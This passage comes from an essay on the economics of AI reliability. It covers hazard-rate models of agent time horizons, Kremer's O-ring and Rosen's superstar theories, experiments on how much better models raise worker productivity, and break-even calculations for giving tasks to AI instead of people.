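The model is equivalent to the chain of steps but doesn't require defining a step. Ord found that it fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one fewer parameter. It predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is 0.32 times its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the measured ratio was 0.25, which he considered close enough given the noise. The fit is worse across models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports 80% horizons that are 4 to 6 times shorter than the 50% horizons, while a constant failure rate would make them about 3 times shorter.

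Human results depart much further from the model. In METR's data, people completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks. If their chance of failing per hour were constant, they would have completed 0.4 percent of the 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20 percent. People may be better at recovering from mistakes, or the average may combine people of very different ability.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord gave up the constant rate after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve,

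S(t) = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ),

where S is the chance of completing a task of length t and s sets the overall scale. If k is 1, the hazard rate is constant. Below 1 it falls as the task goes on, and above 1 it rises. Hamilton's estimates clustered around 0.6 for AI agents and came to about 0.37 for people.

The return on capability depends on k. Cutting the hazard rate to a tenth throughout a task lengthens the 50% horizon by a factor of 10^(1/k). That factor is 10 when k is 1, as in the simple chain, about 46 when k is 0.6, and only about 3 when k is 2. So an agent that becomes less likely to fail as a task goes on gains more from each extra nine of reliability than the simple formula predicts, and one that becomes more likely to fail gains less.

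Hamilton's fit can't establish which of these is true, because it averages over tasks of different difficulty. Suppose an agent has a 90 percent chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 10 percent chance for each hour of a hard one. With equal numbers of both, it completes 50 percent of one-hour tasks and 41 percent of two-hour tasks. Someone who assumed a single constant failure rate for all tasks would predict 25 percent for the two-hour tasks from the one-hour result. The hourly failure rate therefore appears to fall as tasks get longer, even though it is constant within each task.

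In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) tried to separate the two effects by looking at repeated runs of the same task. If the failure rate is constant, completing a one-hour task twice is as likely as completing a two-hour task once. If the rate rises during a task, the second hour of a long task is riskier than a fresh first hour, so two successes on the short task are more likely than one on the long task. In METR's data, no model's 95 percent confidence interval lay entirely in the range indicating a falling rate. For all five frontier models in METR's first data release, the intervals lay entirely in the range indicating a rising rate, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches.

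The results from the second data release are less clear. Nine of the ten frontier models again showed a rising rate when Zhao used all tasks, but none did when Zhao kept only the tasks on which METR had timed people. The method also assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. If longer tasks are also a harder kind of task, the same pattern would appear even if the rate didn't rise. Taken at face value, Zhao's median estimate for frontier models in the second release implies that a tenfold cut in errors lets models complete tasks only a little over three times as long. In Sinha's experiment, mistakes led to more mistakes, which could explain a rising rate, but models that reason before answering did not seem to have this problem.

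Customers who need high reliability face even more uncertainty. For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, a constant rate gives a 99% horizon of just under nine minutes, while the flexible curve with k at 0.6 gives about half a minute. METR's curve gives a 99% horizon about 20 times longer than the flexible curve does, and Ord says the data don't show which to prefer. Even so, better models have rapidly lengthened the tasks they can do at both 50% and 80% reliability. METR found that these horizons doubled every 207 and 204 days, respectively.

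### Mistakes that someone can repair

In every version of the chain so far, the first mistake makes the whole task fail. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion objected that most everyday errors are harmless, since someone who picks up the wrong object from a desk puts it down and takes the right one.

Suppose a worker gets 90 percent of steps right, and a check catches nine tenths of the errors in time for the worker to try again. The chance that an error slips through is then about 1.1 percent per step, and the length of task the worker can complete half the time rises from about 7 steps to 63. The check helps almost as much as raising the worker's accuracy to 99 percent would, but it requires about 10 percent more attempts, plus the work of checking.

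If the check catches every error, the job always gets done, and better accuracy only saves repeated attempts. The average number of attempts per step falls from 1.11 at 90 percent accuracy to 1.01 at 99 percent and 1.001 at 99.9 percent. The savings shrink by a factor of about ten with each added nine, as the insurer's gains did. Chains therefore give growing returns when errors stay hidden or can't be undone, and shrinking returns when someone can easily find and fix them.

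Models have become better at recovering from mistakes. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* compares about 30 failed attempts by an early version of GPT-4 with about 30 by a later model, and reports that the later model was much more likely to adapt after a mistake instead of repeating the same action. The sample is small, and the researchers judged the attempts by reading them.

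### One weak step in a product

Economists studied such chains before anyone applied them to AI. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, began with the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one kind, the O-ring seals, malfunctioned in the cold. In his model, a product takes n tasks, and a worker's skill q is the average share of the product's full value that survives that worker's task. Ignoring equipment, the product's expected value is its full value multiplied by q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ.

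A product that would be worth $1 million if all ten of its tasks were done perfectly is worth $599,000 on average when each worker has a skill of 0.95. Raising one worker's skill to 0.99 adds $25,000, but raising all ten adds $306,000, more than ten times as much. The same improvement in one worker adds $37,000 if the other nine have a skill of 0.99, but under $2,000 if they are at 0.70. This is why, in the model, firms with good workers bid the most for other good workers, and small differences in skill lead to large differences in wages.

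The same arithmetic applies if AI takes over some of the tasks. Suppose AI does nine tasks with a skill of 0.99, and the skill on the tenth is only 0.50. Cutting the AI's errors by 90% on all nine tasks adds $39,000 to the expected value, while raising the weak task from 0.50 to 0.60 adds $91,000. A developer could deliver a much better model and see little benefit until someone improves the remaining task.

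Kremer also assumes that quantity can't replace quality, so two mediocre chefs can't replace one good one. If that holds for AI, running more copies of a weak model won't replace a strong one. However, the formula for useful AI labour by Cunningham and colleagues lets more copies make up for lower capability. Sinha and colleagues have some preliminary evidence that supports Kremer's assumption. When a model made several attempts at the additions and took a majority vote, it could handle only slightly longer jobs.

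Skill in this model can't exceed 1, so the value of a given product is capped too. With ten tasks, raising everyone's skill from 0.90 to 0.99 adds $556,000, but raising it again to 0.999 adds only $86,000. Gains keep growing if better workers can move on to more complicated products, as they do in Kremer's model. In a version where workers do the tasks in order and can detect mistakes early, the most skilled workers go last, where accuracy is worth most. A mistake in an item that has already taken $10,000 of work wastes a hundred times as much as one in an item that has taken $100.

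Two recent papers apply similar ideas to AI and conclude that smooth progress can have uneven effects. In Gans and Goldfarb's *O-Ring Automation* (2026), a worker who hands one task to a machine has more time for the rest and does them better. Automating one task therefore changes the return on automating the others, and a firm may adopt AI for several tasks at once after a long period of adopting none. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models firms that let AI carry out several consecutive steps without a person in between, and this also makes productivity respond unevenly to better AI. Both results are theoretical and don't establish how large the jumps are in practice.

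### When slightly better work takes the market

Kremer built on the economist Sherwin Rosen's 1981 paper about superstars, which explains how winner-takes-most markets arise. If listeners prefer the best singer and a recording costs almost nothing to copy, one singer can serve them all.

Suppose two programs prepare tax returns for $50 each. One finds 99 percent of the deductions that customers are entitled to, and the other finds 98 percent. A million customers can see the difference, and they all buy the better program. If the second developer then raises its figure to 99.5 percent, it takes the whole market, and its revenue rises from zero to $50 million. If each customer is entitled to deductions worth $1,000, the improved program finds each of them an extra $5, or $5 million in total. The developer gains ten times as much as its customers do because its new revenue used to go to its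 rival.

This payoff depends on rank, so if both developers improve by the same amount, neither gains customers. The payoff is also smaller when serving another customer is expensive, when customers can't judge quality, or when the better product costs much more to make. An AI system that needs a lot of inference compute for each answer leaves more room for cheaper competitors than a recording does.

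*Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* models an economy in which firms need all of their inputs but consumers can easily switch between finished products. The worst inputs are then weak links that hold down production, while the most productive firms are superstars that account for a disproportionate share of national output. Because firms also use one another's products, these effects can produce 50-fold differences in income between countries. A better AI model might therefore have a large effect as the best product in one market and almost none as an input where something else limits production.

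### Does value grow faster than cost?

In *Three Observations* (2025), Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that the social and economic value of equal steps in intelligence grows super-exponentially. He concluded that he saw no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future.

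The claim about value requires a scale for intelligence, which the logarithm provides. Suppose intelligence rises by one point whenever resources grow tenfold. Exponential growth in value then means that each point multiplies value by the same number, and super-exponential growth means that the multiplier rises with each point. The table starts from $1 billion of resources that produce $2 billion of value.

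| Resources | Value if each point multiplies it by 5 | Value if each point multiplies it by 10 | Value if the multiplier is 5, then 10, then 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| $10 billion | $10 billion | $20 billion | $10 billion |
| $100 billion | $50 billion | $200 billion | $100 billion |
| $1 trillion | $250 billion | $2 trillion | $2 trillion |

With a constant multiplier of 5, the last step costs $900 billion and adds $200 billion. With a multiplier of 10, each dollar brings in as much as the one before. If the multiplier keeps rising, it eventually passes 10, and from then on each dollar brings in more than the one before.

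Altman gives no measure of value and no evidence for a rising multiplier. We can test the claim roughly using the relationship between compute and time horizons, in which ten times the training compute goes with a horizon perhaps eight times as long. If customers paid in proportion to the length of the job, the multiplier would be 8, and marginal returns per unit of compute would fall slightly. The multiplier would pass 10 only if a job twice as long were worth more than about 2.15 times as much. That is possible if, for example, an agent that finishes a whole project saves a manager the work of dividing it up. Super-exponential growth would require this premium on longer jobs to keep increasing as the jobs got longer.

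Ord told the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that halving a model's remaining error takes a million times the compute. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, halving the avoidable error takes less, about a hundred times the compute. If errors on the steps of a task fell no faster than that, a hundred times the compute would only double the number of steps a model could complete in a row at the same success rate. Time horizons have grown much faster, so errors in predicting the next word are probably a poor guide to errors in carrying out a job.

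Altman's claim also requires that the logarithmic relationship continues, that enough valuable long jobs exist, and that physical inputs such as laboratories don't delay those jobs. His conclusion about investment depends on weaker assumptions. If $1 billion of resources already produced $100 billion of value, and each tenfold increase in resources multiplied that value by 5, the next three increases would be worthwhile for society. An investor would also want to know how much of that value the developer could collect.

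### Which work has which payoff

In routine work on separate items, there is a limit to how much greater accuracy can save. A company that processes 10,000 invoices a month and spends $20 correcting each error saves $1,800 a month when accuracy rises from 99 to 99.9 percent, but only another $180 when it rises to 99.99 percent. Transcribing calls and translating product descriptions are similar, although lower costs may bring in more orders and raise the limit for a while.

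Returns can grow with each added nine of reliability (from 99% to 99.9%, for example) in long jobs where an early error stays hidden, such as moving a company's records to a new database or running a server for weeks without supervision. Designing an aircraft or preparing a drug for approval more closely resembles O-ring production, in which one bad part can spoil the rest. The return on better AI then depends on who or what does the remaining tasks. Financial trading, consumer software and races for a patent reward the best competitor.

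The same occupation can contain several of these payoffs. A programmer fixing a bug in code with thorough automatic tests can try again after a failure, but one sending an update to a satellite may get only one attempt. A company that invests in better tests can use a less accurate model, and then gains less from buying a more accurate one.

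## How much more do people get done when their AI assistant improves?

Programmers, lawyers and consultants who use AI at work mostly read its drafts and decide what to keep, so the result depends on them as well as on the model. Researchers usually give some workers an AI model and others none, which measures the average return on everything the model can do. To measure the marginal return on a better model, they have to give different workers different models, and few have done that.

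*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) reports an experiment that randomly assigned over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to use one of 13 language models, ranging from Llama 2 to GPT-5, or no AI. Most participants came from Prolific, an online platform for recruiting people to studies, and about 90 percent of applicants failed the screening for professional competence. The tasks took 26 minutes on average. For example, an analyst might interpret a statistical test, and a manager might correct a junior colleague's report on opening a textile factory in Greece. Experienced professionals graded the work on a seven-point scale. Acceptable work earned $15, and a grade of 5 or more earned another $15, so people could raise their pay per minute by working faster or better.

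### What having any AI was worth

Merali first compared everyone who had AI with everyone who didn't. After adjustment for differences between tasks, people with AI earned $1.24 a minute before bonuses, compared with $0.69 for people without it, a difference of 81 percent. Their average grade was 3.91, compared with 3.32. With bonuses included, they earned 146 percent more per minute.

People with AI earned 81 percent more per minute after adjusting for tasks, but they finished only about 10 percent sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance. Both figures can be right because very quick finishes greatly raise average earnings per minute. Two people who each take 25 minutes over a $15 task earn $0.60 a minute. If one takes 5 minutes and the other 45, their average time is still 25 minutes, but their average earnings are $1.67 a minute. A few participants who submitted a model's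 draft almost at once could therefore have raised the average a lot. Without the adjustment for tasks, earnings rose 50 percent, from $0.98 to $1.47 a minute. The 10 percent figure is more useful to an employer estimating how many hours a team will save, although Merali uses the 81 percent to project gains for the US economy.

### What a better model added

Tasks took 8 percent less time with each additional year of model progress, measured by release date. That is about two minutes on a 25-minute task. If release date made no difference, a drop this large would appear by chance about 4 percent of the time.

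But the estimate mixes the effect of a better model with the effect of having any model at all. Merali counted release dates in months since the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and placed the people without AI at month zero. If every model had come out two years after that launch and cut a 25-minute task to 22.5 minutes, a line from the people without AI to the people with it would still fall by about 5 percent a year, even though no model was better than another.

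The estimate for training compute avoids this problem because it uses only the people who had AI. A tenfold increase in compute was associated with roughly 6 percent less time. But the estimate is very imprecise (p ≈ 0.31). Its standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval from a 16 percent fall in time to a 6 percent rise, so the experiment can't rule out that more compute saved no time.

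Merali also divided the yearly gain between compute and algorithmic progress. Training compute grew about sixfold a year in the sample, which at the estimated slope would cut task time by 4.8 percent a year. Subtracting that from the total of 8.3 percent leaves 3.5 percent for better methods, a split of about 58 to 42. The estimate for compute is so uncertain that its true share could be anything from none of the gain to all of it. The two slopes used in the subtraction also cover different groups, since only one includes people who worked without AI. As with the ECI, the slope for compute probably includes some of the gain from better methods.

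If the 6 percent is correct, the elasticity of task time to training compute is about −0.03. Spending $1 billion on a training run instead of $100 million would then save a user 1.5 minutes on a 25-minute task, which is worth $1 at a wage of $40 an hour. The additional $900 million would pay for itself after 900 million tasks. The next tenfold increase would cost another $9 billion and save slightly less time per task, so it would need more than 9 billion tasks. The same tenfold increase in compute is associated with a time horizon perhaps eight times as long for a model working alone, but a person who uses the model as an assistant on short tasks gets little of that benefit.

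### Better drafts, but no better reports

Merali also had 11 of the models do the writing and analysis tasks on their own. The same kind of expert graded their work, and each tenfold increase in training compute raised the average grade by 0.51 points. The best models scored above 6, while people without AI averaged 3.52 on these tasks.

People who had AI scored about 4.35 on average, whichever model they used. The weaker models scored 3.3 to 3.7 on their own, so people using them improved on the model's work. People using the strongest models submitted work that scored one or two points lower than the model's own. The slope for assisted work was −0.03 points per tenfold increase in compute, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

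Merali suggests that people can improve a draft only if it is not much better than what they would write themselves, and that they make an excellent draft worse by editing it towards their own standard. A manager might delete a caveat that seems fussy, or replace a correct figure with one that looks more plausible.

People may also have stopped when the work seemed good enough. A grade of 7 paid no more than a grade of 5, so they had no financial reason to aim higher. This can't be the whole explanation, because the average grade was below the bonus threshold. Many users of the strongest models could have earned another $15 by submitting the model's work unchanged, but they either didn't know that or never got such a draft. A participant might have asked only for an outline or a few paragraphs, whereas the models working alone answered the full task description. Merali's experiment was not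 designed to tell these explanations apart.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, offers a model in which quality stays flat even though workers behave sensibly. The worker checks a draft until further checking costs more time than it is expected to save. Let q be the share of drafts that contain an error, κ the average number of minutes needed to find an error that is there, R the minutes needed to repair it, and c the minutes it costs later if nobody catches it. The best checking time is

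V = κ · ln(q / q†), where q† = κ / (c − R),

as long as q is above q†. If κ is 5, R is 10 and c is 600, then q† is 0.85 percent. A worker should check for about 18 minutes when 30 percent of drafts contain an error and for about 6 minutes when 3 percent do. In both cases, 0.85 percent of the finished work still contains an error, so a better model saves time but doesn't improve quality. Quality improves only when the model's error rate falls below 0.85 percent and the worker stops checking. This fits Merali's pattern of somewhat faster work at the same grade. It doesn't explain why people made the best drafts worse, because a checker in Lijo's model only ever removes errors.

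The flat result comes from 167 submissions, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.33 to +0.27 points per tenfold increase in compute. So people probably didn't gain as much as the models did, but they could have gained half as much. The result on these tasks also depends on how people without AI are counted. When Merali included them as month zero, grades rose by 0.38 points per year of model progress. That would happen if having some model helps and having a better one doesn't, and the 8 percent yearly fall in task time may partly have the same cause.

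Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) found in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* that people given stronger models produced better work. They gave each of 162 people one of six models, ranging from GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. People used the models to write a message applying for a sales job, make up funny acronyms and get an image generator to match a picture. Telling some people that their model was better or worse than it really was changed how they rated it but not the quality of their work. GPT-5 graded the results, and its scores agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another.

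Pay may be one reason for the difference. Morabito and colleagues gave a $10 bonus for the best submission on each task, so people always had a reason to do better. The tasks were also less specialised than Merali's, and people mostly kept the model's wording in the job message, so they had less chance to make it worse. Legal trials provide another hint that better models can raise the quality of assisted work. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025), a review, reports larger quality gains in a trial with OpenAI's o1-preview than in earlier trials with GPT-4, although the trials also differed in their tasks and participants.

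### Work outside the chat window

AI helped less with agentic tasks, which need several steps and outside tools. For example, participants had to extract figures from PDFs of more than 100 pages, or build a project timeline in a spreadsheet and email it. Access to AI raised total earnings by $1.58 a minute on tasks that needed only analysis and writing, but by $0.34 a minute on agentic tasks.

Merali gave participants a plain chat interface, so the model could describe how to build the timeline but couldn't open the spreadsheet. People had to build it themselves, whichever model they had. A worker with a current agent could hand over the whole job, and Merali acknowledges that the experiment may underestimate what AI can do on such tasks.

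There is weaker evidence that better models help less with agentic tasks than with other tasks. Task time fell by 4.8 percent per year of model progress on agentic tasks and by 10.7 percent on the rest. After Merali controlled for participants' background, such as their ability and experience with AI, the figures became about 9.6 and 10.4 percent, so most of the difference disappeared.

### The earlier experiment with translators

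Merali (2024), another paper titled *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, found clearer gains from better models in professional translation. In the experiment, 300 translators working from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic completed 1,800 short tasks. Each translator did one task without AI, then five more either with one of 13 models or again without AI.

Using any of the models cut the average time from 601 to 414 seconds, a saving of 187 seconds, or 31 percent. Each tenfold increase in training compute cut the time by 12.3 percent (p = 0.001), or about 50 seconds, and raised earnings per minute by 16.1 percent. That 12.3 percent reduction is about twice the estimate for consultants, analysts and managers.

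Quality also rose, by 0.25 points on a seven-point scale for each tenfold increase. Translators may be less likely than consultants to waste a good draft, since they can paste in the whole text and compare the result with the original sentence by sentence. The bonus also required a grade of 6 instead of 5. But the two experiments' quality results may be consistent, because a gain of 0.25 points lies within the later experiment's confidence interval. A larger experiment would be needed to show whether users cap the quality of consulting work or only gain from better models more slowly than the models improve.

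### Software developers in familiar code

Both of Merali's experiments gave people short tasks that were new to them. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, studied people doing their own work. The METR researchers recruited 16 developers who had contributed to large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers submitted 246 tasks, such as fixing a bug, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on nearly all of these tasks. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

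Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed. The developers had predicted that AI would shorten them by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had shortened them by 20 percent. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. They also knew things about their projects that no one had written down, so the model didn't have that information. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI may well help.

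The size of the slowdown is uncertain. Lijo reproduced the 19 percent slowdown from the public data, but found 24 percent when he compared total hours instead of the typical percentage change per task. With a statistical method suited to a sample of only 16 developers, the interval around the 19 percent just includes zero. The data are compatible with AI having helped on anywhere from 3 to 82 percent of the tasks.

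This trial compared working with and without AI, using models from a single six-month period, so it can't show how much a better model would help. METR (2026) came closer with a second trial, begun in August 2025, that included 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, returning developers now took 18 percent less time (with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more), and new developers took 4 percent less (15 percent less to 9 percent more).

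The returning developers' time per task with AI fell from 119 to 82 percent of their time without it, a drop of 31 percent in well under a year. If better models had caused the whole drop, the marginal return would be far higher than in Merali's experiments. But the developers had also switched to agentic tools such as Claude Code and gained practice, and they may have chosen different tasks.

METR considers the second trial unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people more selective. Some developers ran several agents at once, and it is unclear how much time to count for one task if the developer is working on another while the agent runs. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger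 than its estimates, but calls the data only very weak evidence of how much larger.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) supports the suspicion that the missing tasks matter. It estimates a 6 percent speedup over the whole sample, but 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The first trial may have had the same problem on a smaller scale. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that he had not submitted tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI.

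Developers' estimates suggest that the benefit of AI tools rose steeply. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), respondents said AI tools had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. The 2025 estimate looks doubtful because METR's first trial measured a slowdown in that period, although among different people. METR's staff, who knew how badly the developers in that trial had misjudged AI's effect on their work, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

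### When AI makes the work worse

Unlike the developers, consultants in another experiment saved time with AI, but they got more answers wrong. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2026) reports a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. One group had no AI, one had GPT-4, and one had GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. On 18 product-development tasks that suited the model, consultants with AI completed 12.2 percent more tasks, worked 25.1 percent faster and produced better work.

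The researchers also chose a business problem that looked like ordinary consulting but that GPT-4 handled badly.

| | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84% | 38 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 31 minutes |
| GPT-4 and introduction to prompting | 60% | 26 minutes |

The AI users' answers also scored higher for coherence, so a manager might well have preferred them. Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary between the two kinds of task jagged because tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it. Using the figures for the group that had the introduction, Lijo calculates that AI was worth using on this problem only if catching and undoing a wrong answer later took less than about 47 minutes of a consultant's time.

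Users of the strongest models in Merali's experiment would have done better to edit less, while consultants working on this problem would have done better to trust the model less. Both groups lacked a reliable way to tell whether the model's answer was better than their own. A more capable model helps with some tasks that a weaker one made worse, and the gain on those tasks can be large because the model prevents errors instead of causing them. The consulting experiment can't show how often this happens, since everyone with AI had GPT-4.

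Lijo tested the effect of misplaced trust by having Claude Sonnet 5.5 review financial summaries for errors. About 30 percent of the drafts contained a wrong figure. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, no errors got through. When Lijo told it the rate was 3 percent, it looked up far fewer figures, and 22.5 percent of the finished summaries contained an error. The reviewer was an AI with costs written into its instructions, so people may respond differently. If they respond the same way, workers could get worse results from a model whose reputation improves faster than its accuracy.

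### Who gains most

Less skilled workers have usually gained more from AI. The review *AI and jobs* (2025) reports that above-average performers in the consulting experiment improved by 17 percent, while the others improved more. According to Lijo's summary of a study of customer-service agents, less skilled agents resolved 30 percent more problems per hour with AI, while the most skilled gained little or no speed and the quality of their work fell slightly.

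Merali's translation experiment is more informative about improvement than those figures, which concern having AI at all, because it compared how much different workers gained from a better model. Each tenfold increase in training compute cut task time by 21.1 percent for translators who had been slow on the first task and by 4.9 percent for those who had been fast, though the smaller effect could be due to chance. Merali treated speed on the first task as a measure of skill, but a slow translator may just be more careful. The result makes sense if a better AI draft replaces work that a fast translator could do almost as quickly.

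Other studies find the opposite pattern. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) cites research in which experienced people gained the most. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, ran a randomised experiment in which participants taught themselves a technical subject. How much they benefited from AI depended on their ability to get useful answers from the model and check them, and people who were poor at this gained little or did worse. Neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted who benefited. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* also cites a study in which improving users' proficiency raised performance more than replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4. An employer might therefore gain more from training its staff than from buying the next model, at least when the staff are still inexperienced with AI.

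Using AI can also leave people with weaker skills for judging its work. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which developers learned a new programming library with or without AI. Those with AI were not significantly more productive, and they scored 17 percent lower on a later test of understanding, code reading and debugging. Developers who can't find the mistakes in a model's code will have trouble using a better model well, unless it makes so few mistakes that nobody needs to check.

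## When does AI become worth using in place of a person?

A worker who checks and edits an AI draft still does part of every task. A company can also give the whole task to a model and bring in a person only when the result isn't good enough. This saves money only if the model succeeds often enough for the savings from its successes to exceed the cost of its failed attempts.

### The break-even success rate

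Suppose a person's work on a task costs w, an AI attempt costs c and checking the attempt costs r. The attempt succeeds with probability p, and if it fails, the person does the task from scratch. The average cost of trying AI first is then

c + r + (1 − p) · w,

which is less than w if

p > (c + r) / w.

If a market report costs $100 when an analyst writes it, an AI attempt costs $2, and checking that attempt costs $30, the AI must succeed more than 32 percent of the time (32/100) to save money. With a model that succeeds 40 percent of the time, the company spends $32 per report on the attempt and check, plus an average of $60 because the analyst still has to write 60 percent of the reports. The total is $92 per report, which saves $8.

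This company gains nothing when a model's success rate rises from 5 percent to 30 percent, because the model isn't worth using at either rate. Above 32 percent, each additional percentage point saves another $1 per report. The marginal return can therefore be high while the total savings are still small. At 40 percent, the company saves only $8 per report, but the next ten points save another $10.

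As the success rate approaches 100 percent, the saving approaches $68 per report, and the $30 check almost never finds anything. If the company can safely drop the check, the saving rises to $98.

Once a model is above the threshold, a better one is worth the gain in success rate multiplied by w, so a gain of five percentage points is worth $5 on a $100 report and $1 on a $20 one. This fits the claim in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* by Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) that it isn't worth paying for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on many tasks. Their benchmark covers fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design and quantitative trading.

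But a better model doesn't have to cost more. OpenAI claims that its GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 percentage points higher than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at about 5 percent of the cost per task (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026).

### Errors that nobody catches

The formula so far assumes that the check finds every failure. Let m be the share of failures that slip through, and L the cost of each one. The threshold becomes

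p > 1 − (w − c − r) / ((1 − m) · w + m · L).

If a tenth of the failed reports go uncaught and each of those costs the company $1,000, the threshold rises from 32 to 64 percent. At $5,000 each, it rises to 88 percent. The table shows the average saving per report when an uncaught error costs $1,000. A minus sign means the analyst alone would be cheaper.

| Success rate | Check catches every error | Check misses a tenth of errors | No check |
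|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −$2 | −$65 | −$602 |
| 50% | $18 | −$27 | −$402 |
| 70% | $38 | $11 | −$202 |
| 90% | $58 | $49 | −$2 |
| 99% | $67 | $66 | $88 |
| 100% | $68 | $68 | $98 |

With the imperfect check, the company should stop checking once the model succeeds about 96 percent of the time. Costly errors raise the success rate at which AI becomes worth using, but they also make later improvements more valuable. Each extra percentage point is worth nothing below 64 percent, $1.90 between 64 and about 96 percent, while the company checks, and $10 after it stops. The company needs to know the model's success rate to decide whether to check. If it mistakes a 90 percent model for a 99 percent model and drops the check, it turns a saving of $49 into a small loss.

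People make mistakes too. If 2 percent of the analyst's reports contain a $1,000 error, the threshold falls from 64 to 58 percent. Many companies also review their employees' work. In the simple case where the check catches everything, spending $30 to review the analyst's report as well would lower the break-even point from 32 to 25 percent.

### Reports, spreadsheets and slides

OpenAI used the same basic formula in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) to estimate what its models could save on professional work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 test tasks from 44 occupations. Each task comes with any files the job requires, and the model has to produce a finished piece of work, such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the occupation compared a model's work with a professional's without being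 told which was which.

The best model in October 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6 percent of comparisons. The expert graders agreed with one another only 71 percent of the time, so part of any score reflects the grader's taste.

On average, a task cost $361 in expert time and $86 to review, and a model's attempt cost less than a dollar. Trying the model first therefore breaks even when it succeeds about 24 percent of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues had cost data only for OpenAI's models, and their estimates for those models fall on both sides of the break-even point. In the table, 1.18 means that an expert working alone costs 1.18 times as much as trying the model first.

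| Model | Success rate | Ignoring checks and failures | One attempt, then redo failures by hand | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

GPT-5 was 474 times cheaper than an expert per attempt, but trying it first would have cut the cost of a finished job by only about 15 percent, or $54. GPT-4o was even cheaper per attempt but would have added $41 per job. These are calculations, since nobody timed professionals using the models this way.

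The last column assumes that the expert keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough, and that every attempt has the same chance of success. This overstates the benefit of using AI if the model fails repeatedly at the same hard tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues think it understates the benefit, because an expert would correct the prompt after each failure and get faster at checking.

A customer's standards can matter more than the choice of model. The estimates count an attempt as a success only if it is at least as good as an expert's work. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing entries, they most often called them acceptable but weaker than the professional's, and they rated about 29 percent bad or catastrophic. If GPT-5 lost 61 percent of the comparisons, about 18 percent of all its work was unfit for use. For a customer who accepts any usable work, the success rate would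 be 82 percent and the saving about $210 a job instead of $54.

That customer would still need the check. The experts called about 3 percent of the losing entries catastrophic, for example because they gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud. That is nearly 2 percent of all jobs. If nobody caught these mistakes and each cost $10,000, the expected loss would be about $180 a job, half of what the expert charges.

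Above the threshold, each additional percentage point is worth $3.61 on a $361 job. Prompting GPT-5 to inspect its files before submitting them raised its score by 5 points, which would save $18 a job without improving the model. OpenAI now has an internal successor to the test, GDPval v2, with longer assignments. IBTimes UK reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra. That would be worth another $22 on a $361 job if the older model was already above the threshold.

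### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index uses projects that clients had already paid freelancers to do. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, built it with Scale AI. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the 240 projects come from 358 freelancers on Upwork. The median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the average price was about $633. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone. Another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company.

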